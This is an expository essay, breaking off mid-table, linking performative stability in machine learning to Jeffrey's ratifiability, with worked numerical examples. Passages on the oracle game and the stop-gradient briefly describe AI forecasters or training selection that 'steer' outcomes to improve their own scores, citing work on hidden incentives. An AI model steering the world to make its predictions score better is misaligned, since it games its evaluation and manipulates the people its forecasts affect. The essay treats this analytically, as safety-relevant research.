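# Performatively Stable Models and Ratifiable Acts

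## The two ideas: performative prediction and ratifiable acts

Performative stability and ratifiability are two tests for a choice that bears on the conditions in which it will be judged. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced performative stability in machine learning. A predictive model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its use produces. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in 1983 in decision theory, the study of rational choice. An act is ratifiable if it still looks like the best act available to someone who has decided on it.

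Usually one can settle the facts first and then choose the option that suits them best. This doesn't work when the choice changes the facts or is evidence about them. To apply either test, one supposes that an option has been chosen, works out which conditions go with it, and checks whether it is still the best option under those conditions. In machine learning, the choice of model brings the conditions about because people react to the model, whereas in the problems that worried Jeffrey, the choice only reveals conditions that were already in place.

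### Models that change their own data

Most predictive models come out of supervised learning, in which a computer fits a rule to past examples. Each example z is a pair (x, y), where x holds the features (a loan applicant's income and debts, say) and y the outcome (whether the applicant defaulted). A model with parameters θ, a list of adjustable numbers, takes in x and returns a prediction f_θ(x). A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores the prediction, with higher numbers for worse misses. A common choice is the squared loss, (y − f_θ(x))². The risk of a model is its average loss over the distribution D from which the examples come, and training is a search for the parameters with the lowest risk:

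θ_SL = arg min_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D.

Here E is the average over examples, and "arg min" gives the θ that makes the quantity smallest. D does not depend on θ, so the world produces the same kind of examples whichever model comes out of training.

This assumption fails when people act on predictions. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it estimates a high risk of default. The rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the applicant becomes more likely to default. They call it performative prediction when deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. Traffic forecasts that redirect drivers and price forecasts that set off trades are other examples.

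Their main device is the distribution map, which assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) that results from deploying the model with those parameters. The map has no memory, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution both times. It is also causal, meaning that D(θ) is the distribution one would get by setting the parameters to θ, as in a controlled experiment. The bank generally does not know the map in advance.

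Once the data depend on the model, θ matters twice over, as the thing that shapes the data and as the thing that makes the predictions. The decoupled performative risk keeps these roles apart:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(Z; θ′)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Model θ is in use and produces the data; θ′ is the model whose loss one measures on those data. Putting the same model in both places gives its performative risk, PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). From these come two different ideas of a good model:

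θ_PO is performatively optimal if θ_PO = arg min_θ DPR(θ, θ).

θ_PS is performatively stable if θ_PS = arg min_θ DPR(θ_PS, θ).

To find the optimal model, we judge each candidate on the data its own deployment would produce. A stable model only has to perform best when it and its rivals are all judged on the data from its deployment.

This gap appears in a made-up example where a lender has only two models to choose from. The mild model predicts a 10% chance of default for every applicant, so the lender offers cheap loans, and 10% of borrowers default. The harsh model predicts 30%, so the loans are expensive, and 30% default. If the true default rate is p and the forecast is q, the average squared loss is p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

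| Model in use | Loss of the mild model | Loss of the harsh model |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Harsh | 0.25 | 0.21 |

In each row the model in use has the lower loss, so both models are stable. Only the mild one is optimal, with a performative risk of 0.09 against 0.21 for the harsh one. A lender using the harsh model would see its forecasts come true year after year, and its records would not show that the mild model does better. For this reason, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title as the founding paper. Stability is easy to check by collecting data under the current model, training a new one on them, and seeing whether it does any better on those data. Optimality is much harder to check, because data collected under one model generally reveal nothing about how another would do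 after deployment. Perdomo and colleagues show that a model can be either stable or optimal without being both.

Their survey's other useful distinction is between learning and steering. If φ is the model now in use, the performative risk of a replacement θ splits into two parts:

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ)].

Learning lowers the first term by fitting the current data, while steering lowers the bracketed part by changing the data so that they are easier to predict. Swapping the harsh model for the mild one would raise the lender's loss on current data by 0.04, from 0.21 to 0.25, so a lender that only learns would never do it. The resulting change in its borrowers, however, would then lower the loss by 0.16.

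Firms whose data drift usually respond by retraining. In the idealised version, repeated risk minimization or full retraining, one replaces the model again and again by the best model for the data that the last one produced:

θ_{t+1} = arg min_θ DPR(θ_t, θ).

A stable model is a fixed point of this procedure, meaning that the procedure returns it unchanged. A variant that needs less computation, repeated gradient descent or gradual retraining, moves the parameters one small step at a time towards lower loss on the current data.

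Whether full retraining converges depends largely on how strongly the data react to the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure this reaction by the sensitivity ε, a bound on how far the distribution moves per unit change in the parameters. They measure distance between distributions by the "earth mover's distance", roughly the least work it takes to reshape one heap of probability into another. Suppose the loss, as a function of θ, is bowl-shaped with curvature of at least γ, and its gradient changes by at most β per unit change in the data. Then full retraining converges to a single stable model whenever ε < γ/β, and each round cuts the remaining distance to that model to at most εβ/γ of its previous value. If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may not converge. The theorem needs a continuous range of parameters, so it does not cover the two-model lender, where retraining keeps whichever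 model the lender started with. Under similar conditions on the loss, the stable and optimal models also lie close together, so a firm's loss at the stable model is not much higher than at the optimal one.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the concern that predictions affect outcomes to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would set off activity that invalidated it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Put forecast and outcome on a scale from 0 to 1 and let the outcome be a continuous function R of the forecast. The graph of R runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal at some point, where the outcome equals the forecast, y = R(y). Economists built on this result, but machine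 learning researchers kept treating their data as fixed until Perdomo and colleagues released their framework in 2020.

The field has since grown quickly. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a December 2025 preprint by Fybish and Susnjak, reviewed 84 works. Two of its running examples come from hospitals. A model that flags patients at high risk of readmission can make its own forecast wrong, because the flag triggers follow-up care. A model that forecasts death can make its forecast come true if doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient with a poor score. Some researchers now study performative power, the degree to which a firm can influence people through its predictions, and others study the effect of a prediction on a single person's outcome rather than on a whole population's data. Practice lags behind the theory. Fybish and Susnjak found no straightforward way for someone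 running a model to judge how strong its performative effects are, so they propose a matrix of strength against impact.

### Newcomb's problem and two kinds of expected utility

Ratifiability grew out of Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A being with a very accurate record of predicting people's choices sets two boxes in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. If the being predicted that you would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. If it predicted that you would take both, it left the opaque box empty. The being has already made its prediction, and the contents will not change.

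| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Decision theorists rank acts by expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Newcomb's problem divides them over which probabilities to use. Write S for a state of the world and u(A & S) for the value of doing A in that state. Followers of evidential decision theory choose the act on whose performance the expected outcome is best:

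V(A) = Σ_S P(S | A) u(A & S).

Followers of causal decision theory choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence:

U(A) = Σ_S P(S) u(A & S).

P(S | A) is the probability of S given that one does A. The causal formula makes sense only if the states are facts outside the agent's influence, such as what the opaque box already contains.

In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) considers the case in which the being is right nine times in ten. Taking only the opaque box has an evidential value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both has 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000, so an evidentialist takes one box. If p is your probability that the million is there, one box has a causal expected utility of $1,000,000p and both boxes have $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 for every value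 of p, so a causalist takes both.

The payoffs are the same in both calculations, so the disagreement comes down to P(S | A) against P(S). Taking one box is excellent evidence that the million is there but does not cause it to be there. If the being predicted no better than chance, the choice would be no evidence about the million, and everyone would take both boxes. But the being only has to be slightly better than chance. In *Decision*, a later chapter, Jeffrey points out that one-boxing has the higher evidential value as soon as the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001.

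Jeffrey also gives a case without a superhuman predictor. In 1959 the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the hypothesis that a gene inclines its carriers both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. With Jeffrey's numbers, a smoker who believes this puts his chance of cancer at 9.3% if he carries on and 2.5% if he quits. But he also believes that quitting would not protect him. It would only be good news about his genes, and giving up a pleasure to get that news would be a mistake.

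### Jeffrey's test

Jeffrey founded the evidential theory. In the first edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1965), his only measure of what to choose was V(A), the desirability of an act. Skyrms (1990) explains in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that Jeffrey wanted to handle states that depend on acts without any causally loaded concepts. But Newcomb's problem, in which he thought one should take both boxes, convinced him that desirability sometimes favours the wrong act. Instead of adopting the causal theory, he used the second edition (1983) to look for a repair that still left causation out.

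The repair changes when the probabilities are taken. V(A) uses the probabilities a person has before making up his mind, when his choice would still give him evidence about what the being predicted. After a final decision, he already has that evidence. Jeffrey's slogan was therefore "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." He called a decision ratifiable if it is a decision to perform "an act of maximum estimated desirability" by the probabilities the agent thinks he would have after finally deciding on that act.

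Ratifiability requires deciding on an act and performing it to be separate. People nearly always do what they have finally decided to do, but a stroke or a drug might prevent it. Because such failures are possible, one can suppose a final decision for one act and still compare performing that act with performing another. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, writes a* for the decision to do a, and Des(b / a*) for the desirability of performing b given that decision. An act a is ratifiable if Des(a / a*) ≥ Des(b / a*) for every alternative b.

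Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the being's predictions are right nine times in ten, and that it predicts the final decision, so that performing a different act gives no further evidence about what is in the box. Given a final decision to take one box, the million is there with probability 0.9. Taking one box then has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of $901,000, so taking one box is not ratifiable. Given a final decision to take both, the probability is 0.1, and the expected values are $100,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. Taking both boxes is therefore the only ratifiable act.

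Jeffrey's test depends heavily on the assumption about slips, which did not hold up. His own example was the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each get four years if both confess and one year if both stay silent; if only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten. A prisoner who expects his partner to decide as he does finds silence more desirable, because it brings one year instead of four. Given a final decision to confess, however, the partner has almost certainly confessed too, so confessing brings four years and silence ten, and confessing is ratifiable. Given a final decision to stay silent, the partner has almost certainly stayed silent too, so confessing would set the prisoner free while silence would bring one year, and silence is not ratifiable. Jeffrey also thought confessing was the right answer.

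Then Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher, suggested a variant in which whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably affect the other in the same way. If a prisoner who had decided to confess fell silent after all, that would be a sign that his partner had fallen silent too, and he could expect one year in prison instead of the four he would get if both confessed. Confessing is therefore no longer ratifiable, and silence is. Jeffrey still thought one should confess, so he gave up the claim that the choiceworthy acts are the ratifiable ones. He did this while finishing the second edition, and Sobel suspects that a rueful aside in the book, conceding that the rule does not solve every such case, was added at the last minute. Sobel finds the variant far-fetched, since something that comes between a decision and an act, such as a stroke, is hardly likely to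 hit both prisoners at once, but he still counts it against the doctrine because it is possible. Jeffrey later came to doubt that Newcomb problems are genuine decision problems at all, and compared them to Escher's staircase, which makes sense step by step but not as a whole.

Skyrms gave ratifiability a precise form that does not depend on slips. He borrows from the causal theory a set of states K that the agent cannot influence, and defines the utility of doing B conditional on A:

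U(B | A) = Σ_K P(K | A) u(B & K).

A is ratifiable if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every act B. The act after the bar supplies the evidence about the states, and the act before the bar determines the payoffs. Every act is therefore evaluated with the same probabilities, those given a decision for A. U(A | A) equals the evidential value V(A), while U(B | A) for any other act B is the causal expected utility of B for someone who has learned that he is doing A. This fits Jeffrey's informal definition, but it requires judging which states lie outside the agent's influence, a causal judgement of the kind Jeffrey had hoped to avoid. Skyrms concedes that anyone who has made that judgement can find the right act more simply by maximizing causal expected utility. He thinks ratifiability remains interesting because it is an equilibrium concept for a single decision-maker. The economist Robert Aumann arrived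 at the same notion independently in 1987, in work on game theory.

Philosophers still disagree about when to choose ratifiable acts. *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern, 2018) contrasts Skyrms, who thinks they are appropriate in some situations but not others, with William Harper, who seems to think they are always appropriate. Part of the difficulty is that a problem may have several ratifiable acts or none. Skyrms imagines a nice demon that predicts your choice and, if the prediction is right, rewards you with 1 unit for the first act or 2 for the second. Both acts are then ratifiable, even the one with the smaller reward. His mean demon instead imposes a loss when it predicts correctly, 50 for one act and 100 for the other. Deciding on either act makes the other look better, so neither is ratifiable, and a person who keeps shifting towards whatever currently looks best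 may never reach a decision.

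## How a stable model corresponds to a ratifiable act

The decoupled performative risk, DPR(θ, θ′), and Skyrms's conditional expected utility, U(B | A), have the same structure. In each, one option determines which conditions to expect, and the other incurs a loss or earns a payoff under those conditions. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, connect stability with ratifiability in a couple of sentences in an appendix, but only for probability forecasts. The connection also holds for predictive models in general, which their paper doesn't state but which follows from comparing Skyrms's definition with the one by Perdomo and colleagues.

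### Matching the terms

To treat the choice of a model as a decision problem, let the acts be the models one could use and let the states be the data that could turn up. The rest of the vocabulary then lines up:

| Performative prediction | Decision theory |
|---|---|
| The model in use, θ | The final decision, for act A |
| The model one scores, θ′ | The act one performs, B |
| The data distribution D(θ) | The probabilities of the states, given a decision for A |
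| The loss ℓ(z; θ′) | The utility u(B & K), with its sign reversed |
| DPR(θ, θ′) | U(B given A), with its sign reversed |
| Stable model | Ratifiable act |
| Optimal model | Act with the highest evidential value |

The correspondence oddly splits a bank's use of its model, which we would ordinarily call a single act, into two parts. Putting the model into use corresponds to the final decision, because it settles which data to expect. Scoring a model on those data corresponds to performing an act, and the bank can score its own model or any rival.

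Write P(z | θ) for the probability that D(θ) gives to the example z. Substituting the terms on the left into Skyrms's formula gives

U(θ′ | θ) = Σ_z P(z | θ) × [−ℓ(z; θ′)] = −DPR(θ, θ′).

Model θ is ratifiable if U(θ | θ) ≥ U(θ′ | θ) for every rival θ′. Reversing the signs gives DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) for every θ′, which is the definition of performative stability.

Skyrms's identity V(A) = U(A | A) makes the evidential value of model θ equal to −DPR(θ, θ), or −PR(θ). The model with the lowest performative risk therefore has the highest evidential value, so anyone who chooses models by V will choose a performatively optimal one.

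Suppose we write the decoupled risks in a square grid, with a row for each model in use and a column for each model being scored. A model's performative risk is its entry on the diagonal. The model is stable if that entry is the smallest in its row, and optimal if it is the smallest on the diagonal. Skyrms makes the same observation about acts. To test whether an act is ratifiable, we compare its evidential value with what its rivals would yield given a decision for that act, so the comparison stays within one row.

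He also explains why it has to stay there. Once the decision for A is certain, every other act has probability zero, so probabilities conditional on those acts are undefined, and so are the acts' evidential values. A firm with one model in use is in a similar but milder position. The distribution D(θ′) exists for a model the firm has never deployed, but the firm has no data from it. In both cases the rivals' diagonal entries are unavailable, and only the row remains.

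According to Skyrms, the philosopher Rabinowicz used the name "stability" in 1988 for what Skyrms calls ratifiability. Machine learning researchers began using the word for models more than thirty years later.

### A worked example with three models

The two-model lender had two stable models, one of which was also optimal. With three models, the stable one and the optimal one can be different. These decoupled risks are invented:

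| Model in use | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 6 |

With A in use, A has the lowest loss, so A is stable. With B in use, A has a lower loss than B, and with C in use, B has a lower loss than C, so neither B nor C is stable. The diagonal entries for A, B and C are 4, 2 and 6, so B is the optimal model.

Suppose a firm starts with model C and retrains fully after each round of data. On C's data the best model is B, with a loss of 3 against C's 6, so the firm switches to B. People react to B, and its loss on the new data is 2. This is the lowest loss the firm could reach, but it has no way of knowing that. On the same data A would have had a loss of 1, so the firm switches to A. People react to A, and its loss rises to 4. No model has a lower loss than A on the resulting data, so retraining stops.

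So the firm's actual losses are 6, 2, and 4, and then stay at 4. Each switch lowered the loss on the data the firm had at the time. The switch from B to A lowered the actual loss by 1 through learning but raised it by 3 through steering, and retraining takes only the learning into account.

We can read the same grid as a decision problem in which a very reliable predictor foresees your final decision and sets the costs accordingly. The rows are what the predictor foresaw, the columns are what you do, and the numbers are what you pay. If you decide on B, you should expect to be in row B, where B costs 2 and A costs only 1, so you would wish to do A instead. If you decide on A, you should expect to be in row A, where A costs 4 and the alternatives cost 6 and 7, so you have no reason to change your mind. A is the only ratifiable act, although people who decide on B and stick to it pay 2 instead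 of 4.

Jeffrey's rule also covered cases with more than one ratifiable act. As James M. Joyce explains in the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, the rule was to first strike out the acts that aren't ratifiable, then maximize expected utility among the rest. The counterpart for models would be to find all the stable ones and use the one with the lowest performative risk, which would be A here and the mild model in the lender's case. Full retraining carries out only the first step, because it stops at whichever stable model it reaches.

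### What the act must not reveal

The mapping is exact for Skyrms's definition of ratifiability. For Jeffrey's original idea it needs an extra condition. Sobel's Des(b / a*) uses the probabilities of the states given both the decision a* and the performance b, whereas DPR(θ, θ′) uses only the decision. The two agree if

P(K | a* & b) = P(K | a*) for every state K and every act b.

The state may depend on the decision, but once you know the decision, learning which act you perform must give you no more information about the state. Statisticians say the decision "screens off" the act from the state. Joyce notes that Jeffrey assumed this.

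In machine learning, the condition holds automatically when the rival models are scored on data already collected, because running another model over the borrowers' records can't change whether they repaid. It fails when the firm tries the rival out on real people. Suppose the lender is using the harsh model, and on its records the mild model has a loss of 0.25 against the harsh model's 0.21. The lender then runs a trial, giving some new applicants the cheap loans that go with the mild model. If borrowers respond to the terms of their own loans, 10% of these applicants default and the mild model has a loss of only 0.09. The mild model does worse than the harsh one on the records but better in the trial, because in the trial the act changes the data.

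The condition also fails in van Fraassen's variant of the prisoner's dilemma, where whatever stops one prisoner from carrying out his decision is likely to affect his partner in the same way. The table below sets it beside Jeffrey's own version, in which such slips are separate. It treats years in prison as losses, with a row for each decision and a column for each act, and rounds the near-certain probabilities to certainties:

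| Final decision | Confess, separate slips | Stay silent, separate slips | Confess, shared slips | Stay silent, shared slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confess | 4 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

With separate slips, confessing is better in both rows, even though silence has the better diagonal entry (1 year against 4). With shared slips, the partner's behaviour goes with the act rather than the decision, so the two rows are identical and silence is better in both.

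Sobel doesn't draw out the general pattern, which can be stated in the notation for models. Let D(θ, θ′) be the distribution of the data when a firm has settled on θ but actually runs θ′. If the data depend only on what the firm settled on, then D(θ, θ′) = D(θ), the loss of a rival θ′ is DPR(θ, θ′), and the test picks out stable models. If the data depend only on what the firm runs, then D(θ, θ′) = D(θ′), and the rival's loss is DPR(θ′, θ′), its own performative risk. A model then passes only if no other has a lower performative risk, so the test picks out optimal models. Van Fraassen's variant is an instance of the second case. Given shared slips, Jeffrey's test for ratifiability reduces to maximizing V, the rule he introduced the test to correct.

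The condition can also fail in one row and hold in another. Sobel thinks his own example of this is more plausible than van Fraassen's. A man at the cinema would love some popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the cinema flashes a signal on the screen, too fast to notice, exactly when there is popcorn for sale, and that he will go to the lobby if and only if the signal influences him. If he has finally decided to go, there is almost certainly popcorn, and he would learn nothing about the popcorn if a stroke kept him in his seat. If he has finally decided to stay, there almost certainly isn't any, but if he found himself walking to the lobby anyway, the signal would be the likely explanation, which would mean there was popcorn. Going is better given either decision, so only going is ratifiable. But Sobel thinks it's plain that the man should stay, since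 he is nearly sure that there is no popcorn.

Restoring the screening condition only partly helps. If walking to the lobby after deciding to stay gave him no evidence about the popcorn, staying would be ratifiable too, because he would expect a wasted trip. With both acts ratifiable, he should still go to the lobby under the second stage of Jeffrey's rule, since going is the more desirable news. So Sobel's case counts against Jeffrey's rule whether or not the condition holds, whereas van Fraassen's does so only if the condition fails.

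Skyrms attributes the problem with van Fraassen's variant to leaving the final decision slightly uncertain. If the chosen act's probability is slightly below 1 when deliberation ends, the act and the state can still be misleadingly correlated. Skyrms's own definition avoids this because the probabilities in U(B | A) depend only on A. DPR avoids it in the same way, since the data come from the model in use and the rival model does not affect them.

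The causal judgement that Skyrms's definition requires may be unavoidable. Joyce (2006), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that Jeffrey's worries about ratifiability weren't compelling, but that valid arguments from ratifiability implicitly presuppose causal decision theory. If he is right, Jeffrey couldn't have kept his test without giving up his hope of avoiding causation.

### The oracle game

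Oesterheld and colleagues reach the connection differently, by studying an expert, human or AI, who reports a probability distribution p over a finite set of outcomes. A scoring rule S gives the expert the score S(p, i) when outcome i occurs. Let S(p, q) be the average score of forecast p when outcomes follow the distribution q. A scoring rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q, so an expert who believes q can do no better on average than to report q. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The negative of the squared loss is a strictly proper scoring rule.

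This guarantee assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome. To drop the assumption, the paper introduces a function f, where f(p) is what the expert believes about the outcomes once the expert has reported p. In the terms of Perdomo and colleagues, the model is now a single distribution p, and its distribution map is f. A forecast p* is performatively stable if it is the best reply to its own consequences:

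p* = arg max_p S(p, f(p*)).

If S is strictly proper, the unique best reply to the distribution f(p*) is to report f(p*). So p* is stable exactly when it is a fixed point of f, meaning that p* = f(p*) and the forecast is true once announced.

A hypothetical ticket website publishes the probability p that a concert will sell out. A higher p makes more people hurry to buy, and the true probability is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is p = 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The average squared loss of a forecast p is f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))², which simplifies to 0.30 − 0.10p. This falls as p rises, so the optimal forecast is 100%. The concert then sells out 80% of the time, and the loss is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the accurate forecast of 60%.

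The paper turns this into a game. One player chooses p, the other chooses a second distribution q, and their payoffs are

U₁(p, q) = S(p, q) and U₂(p, q) = S(q, f(p)).

Player 1 wants to match q, and player 2 wants to match whatever the outcomes will be given player 1's forecast. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player could gain by changing their own choice alone. Proposition 6 of the paper is that p and q = f(p) form a Nash equilibrium if and only if p is performatively stable. Because S is proper, player 2 can't do better than q = f(p), whatever p is. Player 1 then has nothing to gain by changing p exactly when p maximizes S(·, f(p)), which is the definition of performative stability.

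It matters that the players move at the same time. If player 1 moves first and player 2 sees the move, player 1 can count on player 2 to answer with f(p), so player 1 maximizes S(p, f(p)) and chooses the performatively optimal forecast. Economists call this leader-follower setup a Stackelberg game, and Oesterheld and colleagues credit the version for predictions to Perdomo and colleagues. In the concert example, players who move simultaneously settle on 60%, while a leader announces 100%.

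The second player needn't be another person. The paper describes an AI that learned from historical data and has never had to consider its own influence. It tries to make its forecast match its world model, which takes the forecast into account. The forecast and the world model then act like the two players, and both can settle only at a fixed point. The paper presents this as a possibility and offers no evidence that any trained system works this way.

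### Causal and evidential choosers

Oesterheld and colleagues make the link to ratifiability in a remark after Proposition 6. They say the oracle game could arise within a single agent that follows causal decision theory and tries to maximize its score. The agent must believe that its forecast p influences the score causally, but that f(p) is connected with the score only "acausally", as the predictor's prediction is connected with the choice in Newcomb's problem. For this agent, they write, the only ratifiable decision is a Nash equilibrium of the oracle game. By Proposition 6, that equilibrium is a performatively stable forecast. They cite Jeffrey for ratifiability, along with a 2021 paper by Bell and colleagues that applies the idea to the whole policy of an agent that learns from rewards.

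They pair optimality with the evidential theory. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves discussed versions of both theories for choosing what to believe, with accuracy as the goal. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a causal version in which the agent deliberates until its view settles would end at the equilibria of the oracle game, and an evidential version would end at the performative optimum.

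The same contrast between simultaneous and leader-follower play appeared in philosophy about thirty years before it appeared in work on predictions. According to Skyrms, Bernard Walliser pointed out in 1988 that maximizing Jeffrey's V is connected with Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader's solution. Skyrms also shows that several players are at a Nash equilibrium if they share the same probabilities, know that everyone maximizes expected utility, and already know what they will do.

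Causal decision theory doesn't always recommend the stable option, because it uses whatever probabilities a person has at the time. In the three-model grid, suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of row C and a 20% chance each of rows A and B. The expected losses are then 4.0 for A, 3.4 for B and 6.0 for C, so causal decision theory recommends B. But deciding on B gives this person evidence for row B, where A has a lower loss, so B isn't ratifiable.

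The pairing also depends on the agent's causal beliefs. In most performative prediction, deploying a model changes the data, and a causalist who counts that change as an effect of the act would also want the optimal model. Oesterheld and colleagues allow for this by assuming that their agent believes the link is acausal. The mapping between the formulas holds either way, because P(K | A) can have the same value whether the decision causes the state or is only evidence of it.

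### Holding the data fixed: the stop-gradient

Most machine learning improves a model by small steps, and software works out the direction of each step by calculating a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. When the data depend on the model, there are two such rates. Changing the parameters changes the predictions on the present data, and it also changes the data:

gradient of PR(θ) = [rate of change of DPR(θ, θ′) in θ′] + [rate of change of DPR(θ, θ′) in θ], both at θ′ = θ.

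Following the sum of both terms leads towards an optimal model. Gradual retraining follows only the term in θ′, so it stops where that term is zero, which for a convex loss is at a stable model. It leaves out the term in θ, which would change the model in order to influence the data.

A programmer can leave out the steering term with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when computing the direction of improvement. Oesterheld and colleagues write it as ⊥ and show that gradual retraining follows the gradient of S(p, ⊥f(p)). Here ⊥f(p) has the same value as f(p), but its gradient is treated as zero. As they note, no ordinary function behaves this way, and ⊥ stands for a command in the standard software libraries.

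In the concert example, the present-data term is p − 0.6 and the steering term is 0.5 − p. At a forecast of 20%, the present-data term is −0.4, so gradual retraining raises the forecast. At 90% it is +0.3, so gradual retraining lowers the forecast. At 60% it is zero, so the forecast does not change. The two terms always add up to −0.1, so following the full gradient raises the forecast until it reaches 100%.

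For this kind of prediction, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that gradual retraining converges to a fixed point if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps, provided that the steepness of f there is below γ/β. The same ratio of curvatures appears in the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues. With the squared loss the ratio is 1, so the slope of 0.5 in the concert example is well below the limit.

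Ordinary training has this effect even if nobody deliberately adds a stop-gradient. The training software has no access to f. The model makes a forecast P, an outcome Y occurs, and the software adjusts the model to improve S(P, Y). By then Y is a fixed value, "sold out" or "not sold out", so the software cannot differentiate through its dependence on P. Averaged over the possible outcomes, the adjustment is exactly the stop-gradient one. Averaging the gradients of the individual scores gives the stable forecast, whereas taking the gradient of the average score gives the optimal one.

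Other training methods bring the steering term back. One could try forecasts at random, estimate the average score of each, and pick the forecast with the highest estimate. The estimates converge to S(p, f(p)), so the forecast picked is the performative optimum. Policy gradients, which reinforce choices that earned high scores, also optimize S(p, f(p)). In 2021, Izzo and colleagues published a method designed to estimate the full gradient.

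The steering term can also come back by accident. Developers often run many versions of a training procedure and keep the one with the best results. If they judge each version by its total score over a long run, Oesterheld and colleagues expect this search to favour procedures that steer, even if every training step contains a stop-gradient. They cite 2020 work by Krueger and colleagues on such hidden incentives. So a developer who wants stable forecasts has to check the selection process as well as the training step.

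The distinction also affects how to measure a forecaster's regret, the gap between its total score and the best rival's. Oesterheld and colleagues score the rivals on the outcomes that the forecaster's own predictions produced. Under that definition, the average regret goes to zero if and only if the average prediction error does, though the forecasts may still move among several fixed points. Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) instead score each rival on the outcomes that its own predictions would have produced. In their setting, only forecasters that converge to the performative optimum have vanishing regret. In the grid, the first definition compares scores along a row and the second compares them along the diagonal.

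Prediction markets come close to the row comparison without any special design. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market in which many traders bet on an outcome that the market's own forecast affects. If each trader has a small weight, the equilibrium forecast is close to a fixed point. Such a trader can barely move the forecast, and so can barely change the outcome. Their best strategy is therefore to take the outcome as given and bet on what is likely to happen.

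## Forecasts that change what they forecast: a biased coin and a bank run

Two examples from the literature include a formula for how the forecast changes the outcome, so we can calculate and compare their stable and optimal forecasts. The biased coin has one stable model and one optimal model, which differ slightly. The bank run has three stable forecasts, so a forecaster who insists on stability still has to choose among them.

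### The coin

Perdomo and colleagues imagine a coin toss that comes with a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. One can think of X as a label for two kinds of coin, one that leans towards heads and one that leans towards tails. The model has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1, and it forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability of heads is

1/2 + μX + εθX.

The number μ is the coin's bias regardless of the forecast, and each unit of θ adds ε to that bias. A confident forecast of heads therefore makes heads more likely.

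As with the lender, the average squared loss is p(1 − p) + (p − q)² for a true probability p and a forecast q. If θ is the model in use and θ′ is the model whose loss we measure, this simplifies to

DPR(θ, θ′) = 1/4 − 2θ′(μ + εθ) + θ′².

On the data from θ, the model with the lowest loss is θ′ = μ + εθ, so full retraining picks that one. A stable model must therefore satisfy θ = μ + εθ, which gives

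θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε).

For the optimal model, we put θ in both places:

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε).

The extra 2 arises because the search for the optimum varies both factors of the term 2εθθ′ and so counts the feedback twice.

The paper gives no numbers for the coin, so take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1:

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when X = +1 | True probability | Loss |
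|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The stable model predicts the coin's bias correctly. The optimal model overstates the bias by 2.5 percentage points but has a lower loss, because overstating it pushes the coin further from 50%, where tosses are hardest to predict.

The optimal model isn't stable, and choosing it wouldn't be a ratifiable act. It has a loss of 0.2000 on the data it produces, while a model with θ = 0.225 has a loss of 0.1994 on the same data. If a firm switched to that second model, the coin's bias would change again and the firm's actual loss would rise to 0.2005. Further retraining would bring the firm to the stable model.

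Retraining also converges to the stable model from θ = 0, the model that forecasts 50% for every coin. The first three rounds give θ = 0.2, 0.22 and 0.222, and each round cuts the distance to the stable model by a factor of ten.

### Why retraining settles

That factor of a tenth is a case of Theorem 3.5 in the paper by Perdomo and colleagues, the convergence result that compares ε with γ/β. This theorem and a later one on the distance between stable and optimal models use four constants between them. Their values for the coin follow from its definition:

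| Constant | Meaning | Value for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| ε (sensitivity) | The furthest the data distribution moves, in earth mover's distance, per unit change in θ | 0.1 |
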